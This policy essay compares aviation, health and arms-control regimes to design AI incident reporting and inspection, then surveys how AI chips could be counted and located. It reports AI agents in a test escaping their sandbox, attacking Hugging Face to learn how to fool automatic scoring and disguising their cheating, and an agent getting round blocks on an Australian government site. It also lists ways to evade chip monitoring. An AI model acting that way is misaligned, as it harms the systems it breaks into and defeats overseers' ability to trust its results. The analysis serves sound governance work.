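The risk of dying on a commercial flight fell from about 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to about 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Better engines, radar and training contributed, and engineers and airlines learned from crash investigations what to fix. Crash investigation works worst when the investigating state caused the crash. In January 2020 Iran's armed forces shot down a Ukrainian airliner, killing 176 people. Iran denied it for three days and then led the official investigation, because the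 aircraft had come down on its territory.

### The Hugging Face incident, day by day

OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could hack when they broke out of its closed test environment and into Hugging Face in July 2026. The test ran without the filters that OpenAI puts on its public products. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with its public models.

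CyberScoop gives the dates of the early warnings inside OpenAI. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) sets out the company's own account of what followed and puts the start of the attack on 8 July. The timeline in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) begins on 9 July instead.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
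|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool at OpenAI flags unusual activity by agents under test, and the run continues |
| 4 July | An internal service fails, and OpenAI takes it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes testing |
| 8 or 9 July | The attack on Hugging Face begins |
| 13 July | The attack ends; Hugging Face detects the intrusion that week |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion, having told law enforcement, and does not know who was behind it |
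| 19 July | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so in public |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full report, alongside an outside review |

If an AI treaty had copied the nuclear convention, the duty to report would have fallen on the United States, which has jurisdiction over OpenAI. That duty could not have begun before 20 July, when OpenAI identified its agents. Even then, the United States might not have had to report, because Hugging Face is also an American company. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents had used four accounts on four other services, which it did not name. If any of these had a foreign owner, the event might have counted as international, but the US government would have learned that only from OpenAI. A duty on states therefore needs a national law that requires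 companies to report to their government first.

A copy of the health rules would have started the reporting period earlier, because those rules apply regardless of who is responsible. American law enforcement knew of the intrusion by 16 July. An attack by autonomous agents was clearly unusual and could easily have spread to other countries, so the answer to two of the four questions would have been yes. With 48 hours to assess the event and 24 to report it, the United States would have had to notify an international body by 19 July, a day before OpenAI traced the attack. The body could then have asked governments to have their AI companies check their own agents. Notification would have achieved little in this case, because Hugging Face had already warned everyone on 16 July, but it would matter more if the victim preferred to keep quiet.

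Aviation rules would have changed the scope of the investigation more than its timing. Counting from 13 July, a preliminary report would have been due by 12 August, two weeks before OpenAI published its own. An independent investigator would also have decided what to investigate. OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, for an outside review, but only of the events between 7 and 13 July. That period began on the day testing resumed, so it left out the warning of 27 June and the failure of 4 July. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* notes that METR had said the review was not a comprehensive search for the root cause. On 30 July a coalition of AI policy and safety groups asked the US government for an independent investigation, according to MeriTalk.

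Even a limited review corrected OpenAI's account. In July OpenAI had said that the agents broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to their test. METR and Redwood Research read about 1,300 transcripts and found that the agents could already produce answers. The agents spent most of their effort making those answers look legitimate, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to trick the automatic scoring. About 700 agents took part. To prevent a repeat, a company needs to know that its agents were covering up their cheating, and it took outsiders with access to the transcripts to establish that.

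### The Australian case

The breach in Australia is a clearer test of international rules because it crossed a border. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent was researching public medical spending in June when it got around the blocks on a government statistics site. The site held national totals and no patients' medical histories.

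OpenAI learned of the breach in August, while reviewing its agents' activity after the Hugging Face incident, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal*. It told the Australian authorities on 10 September, and the agency that runs the site told the national cybersecurity centre on 15 September. A treaty modelled on the nuclear convention would have required the United States to warn Australia as soon as it learned of the breach, which could have been in August if American law had made OpenAI report it. If Australia had been bound by rules modelled on the health rules, it would have had until 13 September to notify the rest of the world, two days before its own cybersecurity centre was told.

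Reporting rules would have helped the Australians more than they would have helped Hugging Face, because a deadline can shorten only the time between discovering an incident and reporting it. OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face one day after finding that its agents were responsible, and most of the delay came before that discovery. In Australia, nobody noticed the intrusion for at least six weeks, and the company then took at least ten more days to tell the government. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that investigators would also ask why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion.

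### What counts as an incident

All these deadlines depend on people recognising a reportable event. There is no agreed definition of one for AI, and the options range from actual harm to near misses to events that never leave a company's own network.

California's law, which has one of the narrower definitions of a critical safety incident in force, gives the largest developers 15 days to report one to the state. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the term covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. The law therefore did not require OpenAI to report that its agents had broken into another company.

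The OECD distinguishes AI incidents, which have led to harm, including damage to property or a violation of rights, from AI hazards, which could plausibly lead to it. Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* uses a single category for any event that did or could have caused harm to people, property or the environment. The break-in at Hugging Face would qualify under either approach. The warning of 27 June is harder to classify, because a company can say that it saw no plausible route from strange behaviour in a test to harm outside it.

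*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) avoids this argument by defining incidents in terms of the developer's own claims. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would have to explain why it believes the model does not threaten national security. Any event that weakened those reasons would count as an incident, which the developer would have to report to the government within 24 hours. If a developer had claimed that its agents could not leave their test environment, it would have to report the first sign that they could, whether or not anyone was hurt. But the proposal covers models already in use, and at least one of the models that attacked Hugging Face was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. To cover such prototypes, the rule would have to apply before testing begins.

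A broad definition also has drawbacks. AI companies run huge numbers of tests in which models misbehave, often because the testers are trying to make them do so. If companies had to report every case, an observatory would receive thousands of trivial reports and might overlook a serious one. Companies might also look less closely for misbehavior so that they have less to report. Aviation sorts events into accidents, serious incidents and minor ones, and requires a full investigation only for the first two. An AI registry could similarly require a short confidential report for internal events and a public investigation once an agent has reached someone else's systems.

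### The scientists' registry and the engineering objection

On 13 October about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published an open letter calling for an international body for AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks. According to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, the body would set standards for containing such systems and keep a registry of significant security incidents. The scientists also want developers to initially keep new frontier models disconnected from outside networks, under independent oversight. They think voluntary promises are not enough. A month earlier, six American companies signed an agreement with the White House that has no formal means of enforcement.

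BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* adds that the scientists want developers to report every security incident in which containment fails, and want the reports to become public eventually. This definition is fairly simple to apply, because an investigator can usually establish whether an agent left the environment it was supposed to stay in, and doesn't need to estimate how much harm it might have done. The definition would have covered the Hugging Face and Australian website incidents. It would not cover a model that helps a customer design a weapon, because that model never leaves its environment, so the registry would be only part of what Mulgan and colleagues had in mind.

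Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the scientists' call for oversight. He has argued that the recent incidents are mainly engineering failures and provide little evidence about existential risk. There is good evidence for the first claim. OpenAI let a test continue after a warning and resumed testing days after an internal service had failed. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* reports that the scientists themselves described some incidents as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". A Lawfare writer noted that OpenAI's disclosure did not describe the event as negligence or a badly configured test environment. A company may prefer to emphasize its model's capabilities rather than its own poor security.

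If LeCun is right, existing institutions might be enough. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, says that the EU's AI Act can already deal with rogue AI systems. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge, told Jose and Thomas that governments should first consider enforcing their existing laws against breaking into computers. But even with those laws in place, the news did not reach Australia before September. And aviation investigators mostly study engineering failures, which is why their reports are so useful to other airlines. LeCun's argument is a good reason not to treat each escape as a step towards catastrophe, but it also strengthens the case for a registry, because engineers can fix a fault only if they know about it.

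The AI industry has come close to accepting this. An alliance of more than 100 companies and other organisations has proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* describes a confidential system for collecting incidents and near misses, warning the organisations affected and publishing lessons, without blame or enforcement. Members would have deadlines, such as 72 hours for notifying customers, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Confidentiality would give companies some of the protection pilots have. But pilots report to a government agency and get a waiver from the regulator, while SAFE has no regulator. Companies unwilling to report can also stay out.

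An international registry would need governments to make reporting compulsory, especially the United States and China, which host most frontier developers. In September, 22 leaders asked governments to share reports of serious AI incidents, but neither country signed, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. The two have instead agreed on a narrow deal on AI incidents. If both passed reporting laws, an observatory could publish what their companies disclosed and compare it with reports from victims, but it still could not search a company's logs for what the company had missed or left out.

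## Inspection: what the nuclear, chemical and biological treaties show

Searching a company's logs against its wishes would require an inspectorate. OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed one on 22 May 2023 in *Governance of superintelligence*, writing that the most powerful AI projects would probably need "something like an IAEA". Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that governments do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Three weeks later, TRT World reported that António Guterres would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, but had said that only member states could create one.

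OpenAI proposes an agency modelled on the IAEA but with broader powers. It would inspect AI systems, require audits, test the systems against safety standards, and limit how widely companies could deploy them. It would cover only projects above a threshold of capability or compute. The IAEA publishes safety standards for reactors, but it cannot order a government to shut one down. Its main binding power is to check what governments have declared and report what it finds. The nuclear precedent therefore supports the proposed agency's inspection powers much better than its power to restrict AI projects.

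### From declaration to Security Council

The IAEA monitors nuclear material through a system of declarations, accounting and inspections called safeguards. Most states accepted safeguards by joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970. The treaty recognises five nuclear powers, the permanent members of the Security Council. All other parties to the treaty promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and must let the IAEA check their nuclear material. The five nuclear powers have volunteered some of their facilities for inspection, but the IAEA may not inspect their weapons.

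The process begins when a government declares its nuclear material and the facilities that hold it. It must also send the IAEA the design of any new facility as soon as it decides to build one. Under an older rule, it could wait until 180 days before the first nuclear material arrived. Inspectors visit during construction and operation to check that the building matches the design.

Accounting comes next, and it resembles a stocktake in a warehouse:

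material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 100 kg and ships 90 kg. It should hold 310 kg. If inspectors measure 302 kg, 8 kg is unaccounted for, which could be enough for a bomb. The gap could also be a measurement error, since some plutonium always sticks to pipes and no instrument is perfect. The IAEA usually sets its statistical tests so that errors alone cause a false alarm no more than 5% of the time. Accounting gets harder as plants get bigger, since a 1% error at a plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year is 80 kg.

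Inspectors therefore also use seals and cameras. They measure a container once and close it with a seal that shows any tampering, so they do not have to measure it again while the seal is intact. Cameras record what happens between visits. An IAEA fact sheet reports 25,600 seals and 1,414 cameras.

During routine inspections, which may come at short notice, inspectors compare the plant's records with the government's reports, measure the material and take samples from surfaces. According to the IAEA, inspectors can go only to the points in a facility through which they expect nuclear material to flow. If the government's explanations are inadequate, the IAEA can request a special inspection. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 sites.

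How often inspectors visit a site depends on how much nuclear material it holds and how quickly someone could turn that material into a weapon. The IAEA measures material in "significant quantities". One significant quantity is roughly the amount that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. For uranium, the IAEA counts only uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Uranium is highly enriched if at least 20% of it is uranium-235. The detection goals below come from the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2001) and apply to countries where the IAEA has not yet ruled out undeclared nuclear activity.

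| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make metal bomb parts | Goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same materials in fresh chemical compounds | The same | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | The same | 1–3 months | Three months |
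| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

These goals leave gaps. A government that had plutonium metal could shape it into bomb parts in ten days, while the IAEA aims to detect a diversion within a month. Inspectors plan their sampling for a 90% chance of detecting a diversion where they want high assurance, but only 20% where they will accept less. The threshold quantities may also be too high. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg of plutonium where the IAEA uses 8. If the IAEA adopted the lower figure, its inspectors would have to visit about twice as often, and he considers the agency chronically underfunded already.

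When IAEA inspectors believe that a government has broken its obligations, they tell the agency's director general, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, a group of 35 states. As *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* explains, the Board can then make a formal finding of non-compliance, which it must report to the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. VCDNP (2022), a research centre in Vienna, counted six cases up to that year: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. The IAEA can withdraw its own technical assistance from an offender, but only the Security Council can order all states to impose sanctions.

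### Iraq's undeclared buildings

Iraq joined the NPT and accepted regular inspections while it secretly tried to build a bomb. The IAEA discovered the scale of the effort only in 1991, after Iraq had lost the Gulf War and the Security Council had given inspectors sweeping rights of access. Iraq did some of the secret work at inspected facilities, in buildings next to the ones inspectors visited, according to *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*. Inspectors missed this work because they were checking declared material, and Iraq had not declared those buildings.

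Even with their new rights, the inspectors needed help to know where to look. According to an IAEA account, the little information available about hidden sites came from national sources, which edited it before passing it on. Until 21 October 1991, Iraq insisted that one site, Al Atheer, was a materials factory. It then admitted that the site also served the weapons programme. Iraq disclosed much more after Hussein Kamel, who had overseen the programme, defected to Jordan in August 1995. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) describes both episodes.

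The accounting system worked better. Iraq had also planned a crash programme to make a bomb from the highly enriched uranium in its inspected reactor fuel. The IAEA concluded that this would have been a "blatant and readily detectable violation". Iraq never diverted the fuel, because wartime bombing damaged the installations it needed. Inspectors were thus well placed to notice missing material, but not to find a factory they did not know about.

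Governments spent about five years fixing this weakness. In 1997 they agreed on the Additional Protocol, which widens the declaration to cover a country's entire nuclear industry, from uranium mines to waste, and the manufacture of sensitive equipment. Inspectors can enter any building on a nuclear site with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already inspecting there. They can also take samples elsewhere in the country to look for traces of secret work.

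The Additional Protocol is voluntary, and 144 states had it in force by June 2025. For 2024, more than 25 years after Iraq exposed the problem, the IAEA could conclude that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in only 75 of the 190 states under safeguards. It was still evaluating whether 61 other states with the protocol had anything undeclared. For another 31 states without the protocol, it could vouch only for the material their governments had declared.

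Inspectors have found it easier to check a government that wants them to succeed. South Africa announced in 1993 that it had built nuclear weapons and given them up. SIPRI (2023), a peace research institute in Stockholm, counts seven explosive devices in the programme, which South Africa had secretly dismantled by 1991. The government opened its records and former weapons sites, so the inspectors could test its account instead of searching for a programme that officials denied.

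### North Korea's exit

In North Korea, inspectors caught a discrepancy early. In 1992 the government declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. The IAEA's laboratory tests indicated that it had separated plutonium several times. In February 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection of two suspected waste sites, which American satellites had photographed. North Korea refused and announced the next month that it would leave the NPT. The IAEA's Board reported the case to the Security Council, which asked North Korea to reconsider but imposed no sanctions.

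A 1994 deal with the United States kept North Korea in the NPT and froze its plutonium production. When the deal broke down in 2002, North Korea expelled the inspectors. It withdrew from the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. Inspectors returned in 2007 to monitor a shutdown, but North Korea expelled them again in 2009. Ten years later, IAEA staff were still following the programme from outside the country and preparing for a possible return (IAEA 2020).

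The NPT allows any member to withdraw with three months' notice, so a government can benefit from membership while it builds up its nuclear industry and then leave. The IAEA did its job in North Korea in 1992 and 1993. Its finding gave other governments about 13 years of warning before the country's first nuclear test, but they could not agree on how to respond.

### Iran after the bombing

Iran is the current test of nuclear inspection. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance because it had failed to cooperate with an investigation into undeclared nuclear material. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined the attacks on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

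Until then the IAEA had known the size of Iran's most dangerous stockpile fairly precisely. Its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) puts the stockpile at 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg. If all of it was at 60%, it contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or roughly ten significant quantities. Iran would need to enrich it further to reach weapons grade, about 90%. The IAEA no longer knows how much is left or where all of it is.

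Attempts to restore inspections have failed. Iran agreed to new procedures in Cairo in September 2025, then cancelled them in November after the IAEA's Board demanded more information. In February 2026 the IAEA saw regular vehicle traffic in satellite images of the tunnels at Isfahan, where Iran had stored some of its enriched uranium. Iran refused its request to enter. The United States and Israel launched a new war on 28 February. In June Washington and Tehran signed a 14-point memorandum to end it, and the IAEA's chief, Rafael Grossi, said that inspections would go ahead (Deccan Chronicle's *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026)). Iran still did not let inspectors into the bombed sites.

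On 9 September the IAEA Board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, almost 15 months after finding it in non-compliance. Russia, China and Niger voted against. When the Board last did this, in 2006, the Council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and imposed sanctions when it refused. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) considers new action unlikely, since Russia and China have vetoes and condemned the resolution.

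Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that the IAEA inspected only one of Iran's 22 declared nuclear facilities, the undamaged Bushehr power plant, in the quarter before the Board's November meeting. Iran's ambassador has said that the strikes made safe access to the bombed sites impossible, while the United States, Britain, France and Germany cite Grossi as saying that no technical obstacle remains. On 29 November Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, argued that the IAEA could not demand inspections while it refused to condemn the attacks (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026).

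Iran had obstructed inspectors before the war. It stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021 and cut off access to the workshops that make its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Inspectors still had partial knowledge of its nuclear program, but they lost almost all of it because of the strikes. The strikes also gave other governments a reason to hesitate before telling inspectors where their most valuable facilities are, because a rival might bomb those sites.

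### Chemical weapons: inspecting an ordinary industry

Nuclear plants are unusual, whereas the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, has to inspect an industry that also makes plastics, ink and medicines. It enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 members. Its inspectors watched states destroy more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons, the last of them in the United States in July 2023.

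The Chemical Weapons Convention bans any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon, but allows the same chemical for peaceful purposes in quantities that suit those purposes. To apply this rule, the convention uses three lists of chemicals. The strictest includes nerve agents such as sarin, and a state may hold no more than one tonne in total of the chemicals on it. The second includes thiodiglycol, which manufacturers use in inks but which can be converted into mustard gas in one step. The third includes phosgene, a poison gas in the First World War that is now used to make plastics. Companies that produce more than certain amounts must report their production to their government, which passes the data to the OPCW.

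The OPCW makes about 240 industry inspections in a normal year, and around 5,000 sites are open to inspection. Inspectors would visit an average plant once in 20 years, although they visit the riskiest ones much more often. Chemical companies helped to negotiate these rules and mostly accept them. The inspections are short, and the convention restricts trade in listed chemicals with countries that stay outside it.

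The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for challenge inspections to look for hidden weapons plants. Any member can demand one at any place in another member's territory, and the accused government has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can block a request only if three-quarters of its 41 members vote to do so within 12 hours. The host can protect secrets by covering equipment or logging off computers. On paper this is the strongest inspection right in any global treaty, but no state has ever used it. A government that demanded an inspection might have to reveal its intelligence sources, would look foolish if inspectors found nothing, and could expect a demand in return.

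Syria exposed the limits of routine inspection. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Inspectors soon found gaps in its declaration, and in 2017 a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people. Russia used its veto to end the UN investigation that had blamed the Syrian government. OPCW members got around the veto by voting to let the organisation identify attackers itself, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights, a very light penalty for killing people with nerve gas.

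### The test ban: working sensors without a treaty in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. It will take effect only when 44 named states have ratified it. Eight of them have never done so: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan and the United States. A ninth, Russia, withdrew its ratification in 2023.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is not yet in force, but the organisation in Vienna that is preparing for it has already built most of its monitoring network. More than 300 stations and laboratories are running. They detect shock waves in the ground, the oceans and the air, and test the air for radioactive particles and gases. The network detected all six North Korean tests between 2006 and 2017. Shock waves can show that an explosion took place but do not always prove that it was nuclear. About two weeks after the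 2006 test, a station in northern Canada supplied further evidence by detecting radioactive xenon that had drifted across the Pacific.

Member states of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization receive its monitoring data directly, so they do not have to trust a summary from its staff in Vienna or from a rival's intelligence service. But they cannot request an on-site inspection until the treaty is in force. Until then, nobody would have the right to inspect the site if a very small explosion left an ambiguous signal.

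Governments could thus build a useful monitoring system for AI before they agreed on binding rules. Detection would be harder than for nuclear tests, however, because a training run mostly looks like any other large use of electricity, while a nuclear explosion sends out a signal that those responsible cannot suppress.

### Biological weapons: a ban with no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 and has almost as many members as the chemical treaty, but it has no inspectorate. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. When anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Russia admitted the leak in 1992.

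From 1995 governments negotiated a protocol that would have added mandatory declarations, visits to laboratories and investigations of suspected violations to the Biological Weapons Convention. They had a full draft by 2001, but that July the United States rejected it, arguing that inspections would not catch a determined cheat but would expose American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. The negotiations collapsed. The convention now relies on voluntary declarations, which many members never send, and on a support office in Geneva with a handful of staff.

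The United States objected partly out of self-interest, but the problem it raised was real. Taking inventory of microbes is pointless, because someone can steal a few cells and grow as many as they want. The same fermenter can make a vaccine or a weapon, and a laboratory can clean it before inspectors arrive. Supporters of the protocol replied that visits would at least make cheating riskier and more expensive. Nobody can tell who was right, because governments never tried the visits.

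### When inspection works

The differences among these treaties point to five conditions that help inspectors succeed.

| Condition | Nuclear material | Chemical weapons | Nuclear tests | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A scarce input that inspectors can count | Yes, by the kilogram | Partly, by the tonne | Not needed, since sensors detect the explosion | No, because microbes multiply |
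| A clear line between permitted and forbidden | Mostly, since undeclared material breaks the rules | Depends on purpose and quantity | Yes, any nuclear explosion | Depends on purpose |
| Few sites | About 1,300 | About 5,000 | No routine visits | Any well-equipped laboratory |
| A benefit for those who submit | Civilian nuclear technology | Easier trade in chemicals | Data from the whole network | Very little |
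| A power able to punish | Security Council, barring a veto | The same, plus loss of votes | None specific to the treaty until it takes effect | Security Council, barring a veto |

No treaty meets all five conditions, and the chemical inspectors manage even though they have thousands of sites to cover and the line between permitted and banned activity depends on intent. But without the condition in the last row, a power willing to punish, a violator can carry on even after inspectors find the violation, as they did in North Korea.

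### Testing AI against the five conditions

AI chips are the nearest equivalent to plutonium. If 50,000 chips, enough for a frontier training run, counted as one significant quantity, the 15 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI estimates would amount to 300. The IAEA's fact sheet lists 230,754 significant quantities of nuclear material under safeguards, so by this measure an AI inspectorate would have far less to track.

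However, the unit for AI would keep shrinking. The IAEA's unit has been 25 kg of uranium-235 since 1980, because the physics of a bomb does not change. But AI developers keep finding ways to build equally capable models with fewer chips, and even OpenAI conceded in its proposal that superintelligence becomes cheaper to build every year and that more groups are trying. If the number of chips needed halved every year, a unit of 50,000 would fall to about 1,600 in five years. Inspectors would have to visit smaller and smaller data centres to give the same assurance.

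A finished model is more like a microbe than like nuclear material. Anyone with access to the weights can copy them and leave the original in place, so an inventory check would find nothing missing. An inspectorate might be able to control how companies make frontier models, but once the weights had spread, it would face the same problem as the biological treaty. This is the best technical argument against the nuclear analogy, and it means that inspections would have to start before training does.

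It is also hard to draw a line between permitted and forbidden AI. A model that repairs software can attack it too, and inspectors could not tell from a company's chips which use it intended. The nuclear line depends on declaration and purpose as well, since the NPT lets a member enrich uranium to 60% as long as its government declares the enrichment and uses the uranium peacefully. A duty to declare large training runs would work in a similar way. An undeclared run would be a violation whatever the model could do, so inspectors could check compliance without judging the model. They would still need separate tests to tell governments whether a declared model was dangerous.

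Inspection is easier for now because there are few sites to cover. The largest training runs need very large data centres, and most of these are in two countries. But Iraq showed that inspecting a short list of declared sites does not help if the violation is happening at an undeclared site nearby. A developer might also divide a run among several smaller data centres. Chemical inspectors would address these problems by setting a minimum size, choosing sites partly at random and keeping the right to visit undeclared ones. An AI treaty would also need challenge inspections that governments were willing to use, perhaps by giving every member a few each year so that a request was no longer an accusation.

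The nuclear analogy is weakest on the benefits offered in return for inspection. Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons accept inspections and get access to civilian nuclear technology, while the nuclear powers keep their weapons and choose which facilities to open to inspectors. An AI inspectorate that copied this bargain could offer chips and models to countries that opened their data centres. This might slow the spread of dangerous AI, but it would leave alone the American and Chinese frontier laboratories, where the race is taking place.

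Companies that want to sell their models abroad might still cooperate to earn trust there, as Accascina argues. The United States and the Soviet Union created the IAEA to inspect other countries and never let it into their own weapons laboratories, so it did not make their arsenals visible to each other. Accascina's claim that they supported the agency for mutual visibility therefore gives it too much credit.

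Punishment would be harder still, because the United States and China could each veto it in the Security Council. Outside the UN, the United States and its allies could stop selling chips to a country that broke the rules. This would hurt most importers badly, but China somewhat less, because it makes some of its own chips. No other country could do the same to the United States, which designs the leading chips and owns most of them.

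If the United States or China broke an AI agreement, the only realistic penalty may be that the other would stop complying too. The United States and the Soviet Union relied on this threat in 1987, when they agreed to scrap their medium-range missiles and let each other's inspectors visit their bases, without an international agency. That treaty is a closer precedent than the IAEA for dealing with an AI race between the United States and China. The drawback of a similar arrangement is that the other 191 UN member states would have to take the two powers' word for the inspection results, unless both agreed to share them with an international body.

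## What could be verified about AI

The value of an inspection deal between the United States and China would depend on what inspectors could verify. Counting chips is fairly easy, while finding out how a company uses a finished model is very hard. Other claims a government might make about its AI fall somewhere in between.

| Claim | How to check it | What inspectors could use now | A good way to cheat |
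|---|---|---|---|
| We have this many AI chips | Factory and sales records, a chip registry | Company accounts, customs data, counting on site | Hold some chips back when the agreement starts |
| They are in these places | Visits, satellites, electricity records, signals from the chips | Visits, and satellites for large sites | Use small or disguised buildings |
| We did not train a model above the limit | Chip records, network monitors, re-running part of the work | Visits, or switching the chips off | Make training look like other work |
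| Our model cannot do this dangerous thing | Tests in a secure facility | Tests with the developer's help | Submit a different model |
| We use our model only in these ways | Resident evaluators, logs, interviews, whistleblowers | Interviews and whistleblowers | Tell very few people |

Most of the technical ideas for the first three claims come from Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Shavit's design has three parts. Firmware, the software built into a chip, would occasionally save a copy of the model weights held in the chip's memory. Developers would keep records that let inspectors work out which training run had produced those weights. Governments would track chips from the factory so that nobody could secretly stockpile them. The design excludes consumer devices and aims to keep developers' models and data confidential. Later researchers have mostly tried to build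 these parts or find substitutes for them.

### Counting the chips

AI chips are easier to count because very few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that only three firms produce the fast memory these chips need and that TSMC dominates the packaging that joins memory to processor. Inspectors at those plants could record each chip's identity, and a registry could then track it to a data centre and through to disposal. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the readiness of 20 such mechanisms. Ansari judged that a registry needs engineering work but no new science, and that governments can already analyse trade data. A plant that makes frontier chips is too big and complicated to hide, so secret chip factories are not yet a realistic worry.

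Chips already sold are harder to count. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming an owner, and the other 3.36 million belong to small known companies and unknown ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of this remainder, but that about a million chips would still be unaccounted for.

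An agreement would therefore start with the problem nuclear accountants face when they do not trust the opening stock. Monitoring the factories from then on would make it hard to add to the hidden stock, and old chips would gradually wear out or become outdated, but a million chips is a large stock to start with.

### Finding them

Inspectors could start visiting data centres immediately if governments let them in. They would count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, describes this as the low-tech option.

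The high-tech option is to estimate the chip's location by timing its replies to a server. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds of the request must have come from less than 1,500 km away. Such a reply to a server in Singapore would show that the chip was not in Beijing, about 4,500 km away. The owner could make the chip seem farther from the server by delaying the reply, but could not make it seem closer.

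This method would be cheap. Ansari cites an estimate of less than $1 million over several years for a network of several dozen servers, and Nvidia's H100 already has security features that could support it. However, someone who extracted a chip's key could put it in another device near the server and move the chip anywhere undetected. The method would also miss a chip that never replies, unless the chip was listed in a registry.

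To find undeclared chips, investigators have to look for the buildings that house them. A data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat, so investigators can identify it by its cooling equipment. The computers in a data centre with 10,000 H100 equivalents, which draws about 10 MW, fit in roughly 2,000 square metres but need large chillers or cooling towers. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a 2,000-square-metre building looks unusual from above.

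Smaller data centres look like ordinary buildings, since the chillers for 1,000 H100 equivalents resemble those of a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100 equivalents fit in a shipping container with normal air conditioning. Koopmanschap and Barten report one test in which software searched satellite images for data centres. It found every one above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four below that size. Four is a small sample, and intelligence agencies can probably do better than a public research project. But larger sites use different cooling equipment, which is a physical reason to expect a detection cut-off somewhere near 10 MW.

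Electricity records have a similar weakness. Data centres draw power steadily day and night, unlike offices, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. The United States alone has 137 identified cryptocurrency-mining sites, some drawing as much as 500 MW. One estimate puts the number of data centres above 10 MW at 335 to 1,325 worldwide, few enough for a team of investigators to check, but there are 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW.

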